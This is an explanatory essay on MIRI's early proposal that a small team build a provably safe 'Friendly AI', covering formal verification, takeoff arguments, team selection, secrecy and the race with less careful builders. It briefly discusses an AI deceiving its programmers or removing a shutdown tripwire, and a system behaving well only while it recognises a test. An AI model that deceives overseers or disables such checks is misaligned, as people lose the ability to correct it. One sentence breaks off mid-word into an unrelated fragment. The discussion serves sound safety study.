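# Whether a small team could build a provably safe AI, and what it would need

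## The proposal and the terms it uses

A provably safe AI is an artificial intelligence with a mathematical proof that a stated safety property holds under stated assumptions. From about 2000, a small American non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), held that a handful of exceptional mathematicians and programmers might build one. The institute wanted it to be a *general AI*, a system that can learn and reason across the whole range of tasks people handle, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, wrote most of the early texts.

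The plan assumes that a small team can build a general AI and that someone can prove it safe. Either assumption could be wrong even if the other is right.

### From an AI industry to a private team

The original plan called for much more than a small team. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed an open-source project that would grow into an AI industry, because he thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. The end product would be a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can repeatedly redesign itself, using the intelligence it gains each time. He set 2010 as the target date but preferred 2005, since he wanted to build it before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity.

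The institute was founded on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky then dropped the industry from the plan in an added note. A private research team would instead design the seed AI, without open source, because he had come to think the job might take fewer resources. He cited a newer design document as the reason, not a working program.

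At that stage the project looked a lot like an ordinary start-up. In a mailing-list reply headed *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky listed the steps in order: get tax-exempt status, work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start, raise money, hire "some number of highly intelligent engineers", and begin. Theory later came first. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes realising that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code.

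The version of the proposal that critics argued with has two steps, which Sotala and a co-author described in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*: develop the perfect theory, then implement it as a safe, working general AI before anyone else builds one. Yudkowsky replied that the post was full of straw men and that perfect safety had never been the point, but he did not dispute the order of the steps. Speed mattered because of the other teams. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected that even if one group built a powerful AI and kept it locked up, others would be close behind and perhaps less careful.

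The theory needed several parts. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* mentions a decision theory for agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their own source code. (Such rewriting, or building a successor, is called *self-modification*.) Sotala adds a formal description of human values, or at least a method for determining them, and enough of a design to build from. Muehlhauser's *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), written when he directed the institute, says that most of the work would be on AI architecture rather than safety in the narrow sense, and that this architecture work would be dangerous in careless hands. That is one reason the institute meant to hand-pick the members.

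The proposal never had a fixed team size. In 2000 Yudkowsky expected one or two full-time developers at first and, with a major sponsor, a couple of dozen staff, including some publicists. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post mentioned half a dozen researchers. About ten people is a fair reading of "small". Mainstream software products take hundreds or thousands of people. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013), a critical essay, compared the idea with the Manhattan Project, which involved over 100,000.

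A small team can have a lot of money. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026) describes a multi-billion-dollar effort by Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up with eight founders. In 2012, by contrast, Muehlhauser counted his institute among the non-profits with less than $1 million a year.

In a reply to the *Lone Genius Bias* essay, he doubted that the most likely good outcome involved MIRI building most of the AI itself. He kept the idea as a fallback in case general AI came early and no larger group took safety seriously.

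### Why they wanted proof

*Friendly AI* is the institute's name for a general AI designed from the start to keep goals that are good for humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the first full treatment, defines the term as behaviour that benefits people and does not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans. The definition applies however advanced the AI becomes, so it rules out designs whose safety depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since neither would last as the AI improves. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

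He worried about improvement because of the *intelligence explosion*, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better at it than people could design an even better one, and so on. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes this process leading quickly to vastly more intelligent agents. People in the debate call the fast version a "hard takeoff".

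Together, the two make an argument for proof. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel named it the Scary Idea: if someone builds an advanced general AI without a provably Friendly architecture, there will probably be a hard takeoff, and it will probably end badly for people. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel said he did not believe the argument and complained that he had found no clear statement of it anywhere and had to construct one himself.

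Testing is not enough because it covers only a sample of the situations a system could meet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. The paper adds that the inputs a system meets in use drift away from those in the tests, and that a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. An intelligence explosion makes these problems worse, since the program that acts is no longer the one people tested, and there may be no chance to patch it afterwards. The paper uses bridges to show what theory can do. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of civil engineering brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The bridge builders gained good theory but not proof, so the example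 supports only part of the case for provably safe AI.

Yudkowsky's own reason, which he gave in his reply to Sotala, is that small risks compound over many self-modifications. If each modification has a small, independent chance *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals are still intact after *n* modifications is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even if *p* is only one in a hundred million, that chance falls to about one in 22,000 after a billion modifications. So a designer who thinks a rough method has a 40 per cent chance of working may have a chance near zero.

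A proof fails differently. In a 2005 message which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints, Yudkowsky explained that if the underlying axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. The steps have no separate chances of going wrong. This seems right to me​

mbers of both camps as a point about logic. The arithmetic that it answers is easier to dispute, since the billion and the independence are both assumptions. If people, or the AI itself, could catch a corrupted rewrite and undo it, the chances would not compound in this way.

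### What a proof covers: a heater

*Formal verification* means proving, by machine-checked logic, that a program or design meets a *specification*, a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do.

The program reads a thermometer once a second. Below 20 degrees it switches the heater on, above 25 it switches the heater off, and in between it leaves the switch alone. The specification is "off whenever the reading exceeds 25 degrees". In symbols, if *f* is the program, *r* the reading and *s* the current position of the switch, then for every *r* and every *s*:

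*r* > 25 implies *f*(*r*, *s*) = off.

The proof has two cases. If *r* is above 25, the program takes the branch that returns "off". If *r* is 25 or less, the rule does not apply. These cases cover every possible reading, so the rule always holds, even for readings no tester would think to try.

Suppose a programmer adds a boost button that forces the heater on for ten minutes. A tester who never presses it on a warm day will find nothing wrong. But the proof fails immediately, because the program returns "on" in a new case (boost pressed, reading 26).

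Proofs can contain mistakes too. MIRI recounts that Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" digital signature scheme in 2007, and that Hwang and colleagues broke it in 2009. The error was in a four-page proof. A *proof assistant*, software such as Lean or Isabelle that checks every step of a formal proof, removes most of this risk. It does not remove the risk that a program proved correct will still fail when run, which is the point of the joke ("I have only proved it correct, not tried it") that opens Branwen's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*.

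With the heater proof finished and checked, things can still go wrong in three places.

- **The rule is wrong.** A program that never switches the heater on satisfies the specification perfectly, and the occupants freeze. Perhaps 25 degrees is also too warm for whoever sleeps there.
- **The sensor or the room is not as assumed.** A thermometer beside a draughty window can read 18 while the rest of the room is at 30. Or the sun heats the room to 35 with the heater off, and the program has still kept to its rule.
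- **The hardware misbehaves.** The program returns "off", but the contacts in the switch have welded together and the heater stays on.

Cryptography has real cases of each kind, and MIRI collects several. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, which the formal requirements had not allowed for. Other attackers read secrets from the power a computer draws or the radiation it gives off, which can work even when the mathematics is sound.

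More mathematics can close some of the gap. A proof about the room, and not only about the program, requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For example, the model might assume that the thermometer is never off by more than one degree, that the heater can warm the room by at most 0.1 degrees between readings, that nothing else heats the room, that the surroundings stay below 25 degrees, and that the switch works. Under these assumptions, a room that starts below 25 degrees never exceeds 26.1. If the room is above 26 degrees when the thermometer takes a reading, the reading is over 25, so the heater is off. If the room is at 26 or below, the heater can add at most 0.1 degrees before the next reading.

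This theorem is better, but it can fail to apply in more ways, because each assumption introduced with "say that" becomes part of the *trusted base*. The trusted base is everything a proof takes for granted, including the assumptions, the hardware and the proof checker.

### Three claims under one name

People use "provably safe" to make at least three different claims, and much of the argument over the small-team plan comes from switching from one claim to another.

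The most modest claim is that code meets a specification, which is all the heater proof showed before it included the room. An AI might have such a proof for only some of its parts. MIRI thought that early general AIs might be built in layers, with only the top control layer designed for formal proof.

A proof that an AI's behaviour stays within limits is a claim about what happens in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish between verifying how inputs relate to outputs, which can be done without a world model, and verifying how inputs relate to outcomes, which requires one. They use *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces the guarantee. Proving things about the world is much harder than proving things about code. The forum post *limitations on formal verification for ai safety* gives the example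 of a database flaw that an intruder can exploit through a series of individually normal requests. To prove that an AI will never cause this kind of harm, someone has to write down beforehand every way its actions could harm the rest of the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues work through a simple case in which the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. A policy proved safe for *n* steps in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The errors compound by the same formula as Yudkowsky's, but they are in the description of the world, so more careful logic doesn't make ε smaller.

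Proving that an AI's goals are good would require a formal definition of "good", and human values are far harder to specify than a temperature. MIRI expected defining "good" to be harder than specifying security or safety, because it takes a lot of philosophy and people are bad at philosophy. Dalrymple and colleagues grade safety specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. The heater rule would be at about level 3, with other hand-written rules for limited properties.

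None of these proofs implies the others. An AI with excellent goals can do terrible harm because of a false belief, and one with bad goals can stay within its limits as long as something keeps it there.

Yudkowsky's position does not fit exactly under any of the three. In 2013 MIRI said that it could not find him using the phrase "provably friendly", but it later added several passages that a reader had sent in, including one from 2008 about "provably correct Friendly AI". MIRI interpreted him as wanting proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. The 2005 message fits this interpretation, since it is about provably correct rewrites. Such a proof would be about code, and its unusual specification is that each new version must keep the goals of the old one. Because the proof covers only what happens inside the computer, it avoids the compounding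 errors of a world model. But it would not correct the original goals if they were wrong, and the AI would reliably keep them through each rewrite.

MIRI claimed that a Friendly AI with a proof might work and that one without a proof definitely would not. The first claim is hard to object to, but the second is much stronger, and the case for a small team working from theory depends on it.

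## The case for a small team working from theory

Even if only a proof could make a general AI safe, that would not mean a small team should write it. Yudkowsky himself argued against a small team at first. In his 2000 plan, he warned that a project that tried to "go it alone" would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and some rudimentary tools. He wrote that every clever idea makes more work for a closed team, while a clever enough idea in an open-source project attracts more programmers to do the work.

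Even when he switched to a private team in the later note, he kept the AI industry as a fallback in case seed AI turned out to be harder than he had come to expect. The arguments about safety and secrecy came later.

By 2003 Yudkowsky was turning people away. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes his recruiting page from that year, where he wrote that there might be a limited number of slots for "nongeniuses" and admitted that much of the text was meant to scare readers off. A machine-learning researcher who knew the page thought a crank had written it.

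In 2009 a forum reader asked Yudkowsky why he did not recruit from places like Google, Intel or DARPA, the American military's research agency. He answered that this was "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted winners of the mathematics and programming olympiads, other young superstars, older ones with experience, and as much "diversity of genius" as he could fit into a very small group. He said the professional skills he needed did not exist yet, so he looked for talent and speed of learning.

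Muehlhauser turned this into a cautious hiring plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012). He did not think it was obvious that the institute should host the team. He thought preparing for one was worthwhile anyway, because it would leave the institute better run and bring very able people into work on AI risk.

### Insight before code

Yudkowsky thought a few people might be enough because he did not think programming was the hard part. "Code is easy," he wrote in the same 2009 exchange, but intelligent code is hard, and the first step is knowing which code to write. A thousand programmers don't obviously help with that. Muehlhauser expected the team to need a lot of new mathematics too.

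Yudkowsky went further in the comments on *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), a post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. He expected the answers to the hard philosophical problems to fit on a page or less once someone had cleared up the confusion. Dai replied that P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science, is hard even though its answer fits in a single bit (yes or no).

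A short answer may still take a lot of searching to find, and more searchers might help. Suppose ten exceptional people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the key idea. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A thousand good researchers with a 0.05 per cent chance each do about as well, at 39 per cent. So ten people can match a thousand if each of them is a hundred times likelier to succeed, which is a very large difference but perhaps not an absurd one in mathematics.

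However, a large project could hire the same ten people and add 990 others, which would raise the chance to about 64 per cent. Anyone who wants to keep the team small has to show that the extra people would do harm. A young mathematician who commented on Muehlhauser's post thought they would help, arguing that new theories need a few people with lots of creative ideas and many more who can understand those ideas and work them out in full. The economist Robin Hanson, in a long debate with Yudkowsky, doubted that a few insights would matter so much.

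MIRI also had practical reasons for starting with theory. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's participants said that technical work attracted the smartest people more easily than strategy research did. They also expected that working on Friendly AI itself was the only way to learn some things about strategy.

### Safety as part of the design

A team that builds a general AI before thinking about safety may find no good place to add safety afterwards. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008, while arguing with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. It followed from his view, held since 2001, that benevolence was a matter of design features and cognitive architecture.

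Legg warned that people who worked on the theory first, without a concrete AI design, would probably miss important things. Yudkowsky denied that the theory and the AI were separate jobs, writing that "Do the right thing" is "not a module, it is the AI". He argued that Friendliness problems are general AI problems with much of the range of possible designs ruled out as unstable.

In his comments on Sotala's post, Yudkowsky gave the example of a tripwire, a piece of code that suspends the AI as soon as it starts looking for a way to deceive its programmers. Once the AI can rewrite its own code, the tripwire survives only if the AI's goals favour keeping it. The AI must rank being suspended and examined, in those circumstances, above whatever it would otherwise calculate to be best. He called this a hard open problem. It concerns how the goals themselves work, so adding a separate safeguard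 can't solve it.

The details of the code matter too. One of Legg's fellow commenters imagined an overflow error, in which a number grows too large for the memory set aside for it, raising the value the AI places on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰. A theory of good goals would not help an AI with that bug. The commenter concluded that a complete solution to Friendliness would have to include a working AI, down to the hardware.

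According to Sotala, people at the institute concluded from this that Friendliness research might also give them a decisive advantage in building the AI, since it has to settle basic questions of AI design. But a reply from inside the institute, apparently Muehlhauser's, said that the institute's design probably would not be ahead of others, and that they could only try.

The tripwire example is persuasive for an AI that can rewrite itself, but less so for one that can't. It also supports having one team design the AI and its safety together, whatever the team's size. Aircraft makers, for example, build safety into their designs from the start with thousands of engineers.

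### A team that can stop

Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the institute, gave a reason more directly about size. In the passage that opens *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, he says a primary purpose of a small team is to have people who can "actually stop and abandon" a line of research they cannot show to be safe. He expected such a team to set very high standards of proof and to recognise its own limits and biases. Yudkowsky calls this kind of stopping "halt, melt, and catch fire".

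Yudkowsky knew from experience how hard it is to revise one's plans, and says in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he went six years without doing so. An AI researcher who admits to not being ready to write code loses status immediately with the public and with colleagues. Researchers who have raised venture capital and promised returns in five years are in an even worse position.

He thought rivals made researchers reckless, because they could easily imagine another team beating them but found it harder to imagine that their own mistake might kill everyone. Being the best available project offers no protection if that project still isn't good enough.

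Stopping, for him, meant giving up the entire approach rather than pausing for repairs. In his comments on Sotala's post, he accepted that monitoring an AI could reveal that a design was going wrong, but he thought it would be suicidal to then correct the fault and declare the AI back on track. The people doing so might believe it had an 80 per cent chance of working. Few organisations would abandon years of work over a fault they thought they could probably fix.

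A small team would plausibly find this easier. Ten people can all know the whole design, and a doubt about one part can quickly reach whoever is working on another. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a hundred form 4,950. In forum threads from 2010 and 2011, one critic of small teams conceded only one advantage, that they have fewer people to educate in the subtleties of the problem. The critic added that the benefits of teaching make up for the effort, because explaining a problem clearly improves the teacher's own understanding and some of the pupils will have useful ideas.

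But much of the pressure to carry on comes from money and status. A small start-up that owes its investors a product might find it harder to stop than a large public laboratory. Shulman's claim is consistent with this, since he was describing a team with "all other variables optimized".

Dai objected that the team also has to know when to stop. Philosophers have fully solved almost no significant problems, he wrote, and a Friendly AI design would contain many philosophical assumptions, some of which might then become permanent. If the team could foresee that it would never reach Shulman's standard of proof, Dai saw no point in aiming for it. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that philosophers who could not agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures", so he inferred little about his own chances from their failures. Dai answered that he was less afraid of Yudkowsky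 failing to solve the problems than of his getting them wrong "while thinking that you've solved them correctly". This is a serious difficulty for Shulman's argument, because the team that most needs to stop is one that is confident in a wrong solution, and that team would see no reason to stop.

Some evidence supports Shulman's view. A commenter on Dai's later post, *relitigating the race to build friendly ai* (2025), recalled that many of MIRI's researchers had moved to other work because the problem looked too difficult. But they had no design that nearly worked, which probably made it easier to stop. Dai thought they were lucky not to have one. He wrote that MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world if Yudkowsky's ideas had almost worked.

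### Who would qualify

Muehlhauser called the people he wanted "superhero mathematicians". *Building toward a Friendly AI team* gives six main criteria:

- very high intelligence, especially in mathematics, probably at the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils
- trustworthiness, because the team's work on AI architecture could be dangerous if it got out
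- altruism, since the fate of humanity might be in the members' hands
- hard work and determination
- deep commitment to reducing AI risk, so that Google or a hedge fund could not lure members away along with what they knew
- unusual rationality, to avoid philosophical confusion and help the group work together

He admitted that the number of people on Earth who qualify "may be very close to 0", and a rough calculation shows why. One commenter gave "top 0.01%" as an example of a phrase that could replace the medal standard. With that cutoff, if one person in ten met each of the other five criteria and the traits were independent, one person in a billion would qualify. That would have been about seven people worldwide in 2012, and one in ten is far too high for commitment to AI risk.

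So the institute would have to train people. Muehlhauser wanted to start with people who already had mathematical ability, because it seemed the hardest trait to change. The institute would teach them about AI risk and rationality, then concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. It would choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of these, try them out for three months and keep the best.

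Many commenters objected to the reliance on medals. A former science olympiad medallist said that many able people never enter such contests, and that two teammates had gone on to study medicine "to make money". Others said that contestants train for years on artificial problems, which may not help much with research, and that success often depends on a parent or teacher spotting the talent early. An IMO gold medallist had hardly used mathematics since university and doubted that the medal had predicted much.

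Muehlhauser had asked for people at medal-winning *level*, whether or not they had won medals. When someone proposed original research as a better test, another commenter replied that young people have rarely done any, and that an adviser has often planned the research students do. An organiser of SPARC, a summer camp that used contest results to choose its students, defended the results as an early indicator, arguing that they miss many able people but produce fewer false positives than almost any other outside measure available before research careers begin. Teenage prodigies would still be five to ten years from doing research, and a defender of the plan said that the institute could use that time to get them interested in AI risk.

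The medals are a reasonable and easy way to find mathematical talent, but they don't test for the other five criteria. They also don't test whether someone can recognise that a problem rests on a false assumption or abandon a promising approach, which Shulman's argument needs, because contest problems have solutions that the examiners already know. One commenter wanted to add a criterion for this, a strong suspicion that every idea has flaws. The same person asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes if everyone else on the team were a mathematician.

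Another critic doubted that mathematicians were the right people for the job. The Wright brothers needed a wind tunnel more than they needed mathematics, and the engineers Konrad Zuse and Tommy Flowers built early computers without much help from Alan Turing's theory. Someone replied that public-key cryptography began as pure mathematics. A team with no mathematicians might not recognise a result like that when it needed one. The critic's examples are machines that their builders could test and improve, but the case for working from theory rests on the claim that nobody can safely do this with a self-improving AI.

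### Secrecy and supervision

A commenter on Sotala's post gave a reason why research on making AI safe could be dangerous to publish. To build a Friendly AI, a team may first have to learn how to build an AI that pursues any goal it is given, and may need much longer to work out how to specify the right goal. If the team publishes how to build such an AI, people who don't care about specifying the right goal can go ahead and build one.

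The institute sorted its work accordingly. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) invited visitors to work on decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". That year, Yudkowsky told forum readers that he would share any new results on his own decision theory unless they were "classified". By 2013 the institute was deciding case by case what to publish, and the reply apparently written by Muehlhauser mentioned a meeting the following week about whether to publish one piece of progress.

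A smaller team is more likely to keep a secret. If each member has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 18 per cent for a team of ten and 87 per cent for a team of a hundred.

Critics in the 2010 and 2011 threads thought security could be an argument against a small team. One asked whether readers would rather trust five people, probably friends, or a hundred strangers working for fame and money. This critic argued that a handful of people with a superhuman AI might do anything, whatever they had promised, while a hundred are much harder to control. Another compared the plan to "security through obscurity", a term computer-security experts use to ridicule systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work. This critic admitted that the American National Security Agency gets away with some of that, but pointed out that the agency is not a small team.

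The leak calculation supports these critics as well. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of exposing a plan to misuse the AI, the team of ten will probably keep that secret too. Choosing members for loyalty makes exposure even less likely. One commenter on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* assumed that the institute would prefer someone who would lie to keep AI risk low over someone who would tell the truth whatever the consequences. A recruit willing to lie might keep a dangerous discovery from careless builders, but might also shield the team from people who had good reason to stop it.

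Secrecy causes other problems. Outsiders cannot tell secret progress from no progress, and a commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined a potential donor backing out of the room on hearing that the results were confidential. Another expected other AI researchers to dismiss the institute's warnings as self-serving once it became their competitor. In *relitigating the race to build friendly ai*, Dai argued that nobody could trust the checks of a small team aiming for speed and secrecy, given that "provably secure" cryptography has failed years after the entire research community had the chance to examine it.

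One participant in the earlier threads suggested a compromise: publish the theory of Friendliness and keep only the work on building the AI secret. Another doubted that anyone could separate the two. Yudkowsky's own argument supports that doubt, because if safety is not a module, a team cannot publish the safety work without publishing much of the AI.

The best defence of the small team on this question came in the 2025 discussion, from someone partly playing devil's advocate, who argued that a large, democratic project, "some kind of CERN for AI", would probably ignore the same hard-to-see safety problems and still leave its key staff in a position to seize enormous power. This is a fair reply to the view that a large staff is enough to provide supervision. A hundred employees who each see one part of the work and answer to the same director may supervise very little. Supervision needs people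 who understand the whole design and can object to it without losing their place on the project, and Muehlhauser's plan included no such people outside the team.

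## The case that a small team would err or be overtaken

A team that insists on proof takes on more work than its rivals, and MIRI's leaders knew this. At a meeting in October 2013, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Yudkowsky expected only about 10 per cent of the work on a Friendly AI to go into getting its goals right, and the other 90 per cent into building the rest of the AI so rigorously that the goals kept working as it improved itself. A careless rival can skip the work on goals and build the rest to a much lower standard.

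### The race against less careful builders

Joshua Fox and Sotala thought this handicap would decide the race. They cited OpenCog as an example of a competitor. It is a large, messy system that combines many techniques in the hope that they will add up to intelligence. Its builders rely on *heuristics*, methods that often work but aren't guaranteed to, and can adopt a new one as soon as it helps. The institute led in Friendliness theory, where it had almost no competitors, but Fox and Sotala saw no reason to expect it to lead in building AI.

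One commenter replied that a team which understood the problem would reach powerful AI sooner than a team that tried whatever seemed likely to work. But the better rivals will also try to understand the problem, and will fill the gaps by experiment. Another commenter said the institute could get ahead by doing the hard work long before anyone else had a reason to. Someone answered that the institute was tiny and that a rival with moderate funding could quickly outgrow it.

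Fox and Sotala look right about who would be ahead, although OpenCog was a poor guess at the competition. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak expects general AI to be largely a scaled-up version of existing models, which competing organisations in many countries are already developing and deploying.

Losing the race matters only if the winner's AI is dangerous, so Fox and Sotala compared the chances that each strategy would end safely. They supposed that the theory had a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety. The alternative was a rough method that gives only a 40 per cent chance of safety, but that someone has a 40 per cent chance of getting to work. Its overall chance is

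0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

or 16 per cent, which beats 10. They did not want to abandon the theory, only to pursue both. If the two efforts succeed or fail independently and either is enough, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.84, or about 24 per cent. That is optimistic, because if the rough method fails in the first general AI, there may be nobody left to finish the theory.

Yudkowsky did not believe that the rough method had a 40 per cent chance of being safe. He wrote that he had seen many ideas that seemed to their inventors as if they might have a 40 per cent chance, and that he knew had none. His reason was that small risks compound over a billion self-modifications. He thought people who were content with a 40 per cent method would never examine it closely enough to find the problem. Even if the true chance is above zero, the rough method falls behind the theory once that chance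 drops below 25 per cent, since 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

That reasoning assumes a hard takeoff. Fox and Sotala had already accepted that the institute should pursue its theory, however poor the odds, if the first general AI was certain to improve itself explosively. But they doubted the explosion would come so soon. If it took years, some people could control the early, weaker systems while others finished an AI they could trust, perhaps with those systems' help.

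So the comparison depends on *s*, the chance of a slow takeoff. Suppose the rough method has its 16 per cent chance when takeoff is slow and no chance when it is fast. It then beats the theory only if 0.16*s* > 0.1, so *s* must be above 62.5 per cent. Fox and Sotala advised readers to treat an intuitive estimate of 99 per cent as if it were 70. Someone who feels 99 per cent sure of a fast takeoff should then allow a 30 per cent chance of a slow one, which gives the rough method a little under 5 per cent. On these assumptions, their correction is too small to make their example work.

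The estimate for the theory may also need correcting. If 10 per cent is only the chance of completing the theory, and the team then has one chance in three of building its AI before anyone else does, the estimate falls to about 3 per cent. I would not rely on any of these figures, since nobody measured the inputs, but they show that the speed of takeoff matters much more than the difference between 10 and 16 per cent.

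A commenter pointed out a weakness in the rough method as well. Anyone can publish safety add-ons for other people's AIs, but builders who don't care about safety won't use them. Fox and Sotala wanted the institute to persuade other researchers to care. In a reply, someone who appears to be Muehlhauser agreed that this was possible but thought early 2013 was too soon, because the institute would need clearer arguments and more visible progress before it could convince even 10 per cent of the most intelligent AI researchers.

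Fox and Sotala argued that even if the small team wins the race, the AI it switches on would differ from the one in its proof. They compared it with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reasoner. AIXI's inventors believe they can scale it down to something practical, but they had so far built only toy systems. A working AI based on the institute's theory would likewise have to depart from the mathematics, using shortcuts that the proof never covered, so it would need the same kinds of protection as a heuristic AI.

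The institute largely conceded this. In what appears to be his reply, Muehlhauser said that "100% proofs of Friendliness aren't possible" and that he expected several layers of safety, some technical and some social. Later that year, MIRI said that nobody could build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that a formal definition of friendliness captures everything people care about or that the reasoning contains no errors. Its staff tried to avoid the phrase because so many people took it for a guarantee.

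After this concession, the two sides disagreed mainly about how a very small organisation should spend its time. One commenter thought universities and industry were already handling most of the protective layers, such as ordinary computer security, so the institute should concentrate on goals and decision theory, which hardly anyone else was studying. This is a sensible division of labour, but it assumes that whoever builds the AI will combine this work with the protective layers.

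### Mistakes that nobody on the team notices

A cryptography researcher in the same discussion described a false theorem published in a major peer-reviewed journal. A student discovered the error by trying to implement the theorem for a thesis. As *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues, mistakes like this limit how much confidence any proof can give.

For example, suppose a proof puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the proof is flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the chance of disaster is one half. The total is then

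0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.5,

or about one in 200. Making the first term smaller hardly changes the result. A proof assistant can greatly reduce the chance of a logical slip, but it can't check whether the philosophical assumptions in the theorem are true.

Wei Dai objected to those assumptions in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, using a rule of Yudkowsky's own. Forecasters distinguish the *inside view*, a prediction based on the details of a case, from the *outside view*, a prediction based on how similar attempts have turned out. Yudkowsky had written that the outside view does better on problems drawn from "a barrel of causally similar problems", where people are too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common. Dai thought the philosophical parts of Friendly AI belonged in the same class as the rest of philosophy, where almost nobody has fully solved anything important.

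Someone replied that this record is misleading because people start calling a philosophical problem science once it is solved. Galileo, Descartes and Newton all regarded themselves as philosophers. Dai answered that the problems that left philosophy were mostly ones where people could check an answer with a proof or an experiment. He didn't see how a team could use either to check its assumptions about what is good. The other commenter said that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy. That is true, but it doesn't help a team that has to decide whether to switch on an AI. Dai has the better argument, because the most obvious experiment is to run the AI, and the team wanted a proof so that it wouldn't have to find out that way.

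Another commenter doubted that people must solve such problems before human-level AI arrives. The commenter suggested that people could build machines that pursue whatever their owners would have wanted if they had thought longer, or machines that leave their owners in control of further choices. There are usually many ways to reach a goal, the commenter argued, so one impossible step rarely rules them all out. Asked to name one hard philosophical problem that had to be solved first, Dai said he couldn't give one that applied to every design, because each design raises its own. As an example, he gave the problem of formally defining "thought longer".

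The commenter replied that people can remain in control of something without defining "control" formally. This is a good answer for AI safety in general, but it doesn't help the small team's plan. A proof that people remain in control needs a formal definition of control, so the team would still face the philosophical problem of defining it.

Barak would avoid the philosophical questions by having AIs follow rules instead of ethical theories. An AI would obey the rules where they are clear and otherwise do what a jury of ordinary people would consider reasonable. He notes that the American constitution, laws and regulations fill hundreds of thousands of pages and still need courts to settle the contradictions. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected the answers to the hard philosophical questions to fit on a page.

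Under Barak's scheme, people can correct a bad rule later, so a philosophical mistake need not be permanent. He admits the scheme has a drawback, since his AI would never act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. He also admits that nobody yet knows how to make an AI comply this reliably.

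A team that does take on the philosophy has to notice when it is wrong. Yudkowsky told Dai that he would be nervous if someone who thought like him had spent decades on one of the problems he planned to solve. His example of such a thinker was Gary Drescher, who had reached the same answer on free will. Dai asked why he would stop at Drescher, since the inventors of utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction (a formal method of predicting data) had all missed problems that other people found later. Dai had also written several posts on why he was not satisfied with Yudkowsky's claimed solution to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean.

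At the October 2013 meeting, three outsiders questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that people who propose Friendly AI designs hardly ever attack their own ideas the way computer-security experts do. When he started, he had discarded about ten designs before the one he published in 2001, which he now considered "also crap".

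Yudkowsky's visitors doubted that he could judge which other people were self-critical, though they did not doubt that he was. Amodei asked for an example from outside Friendly AI, because inside it Yudkowsky was using his own standards to show that his standards were rare. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky was measuring people's ability by how much they agreed with things he found obvious. Karnofsky said that fields are often good at criticism even when the individuals in them are not, and Yudkowsky agreed that researchers have an incentive to criticise other people's theories.

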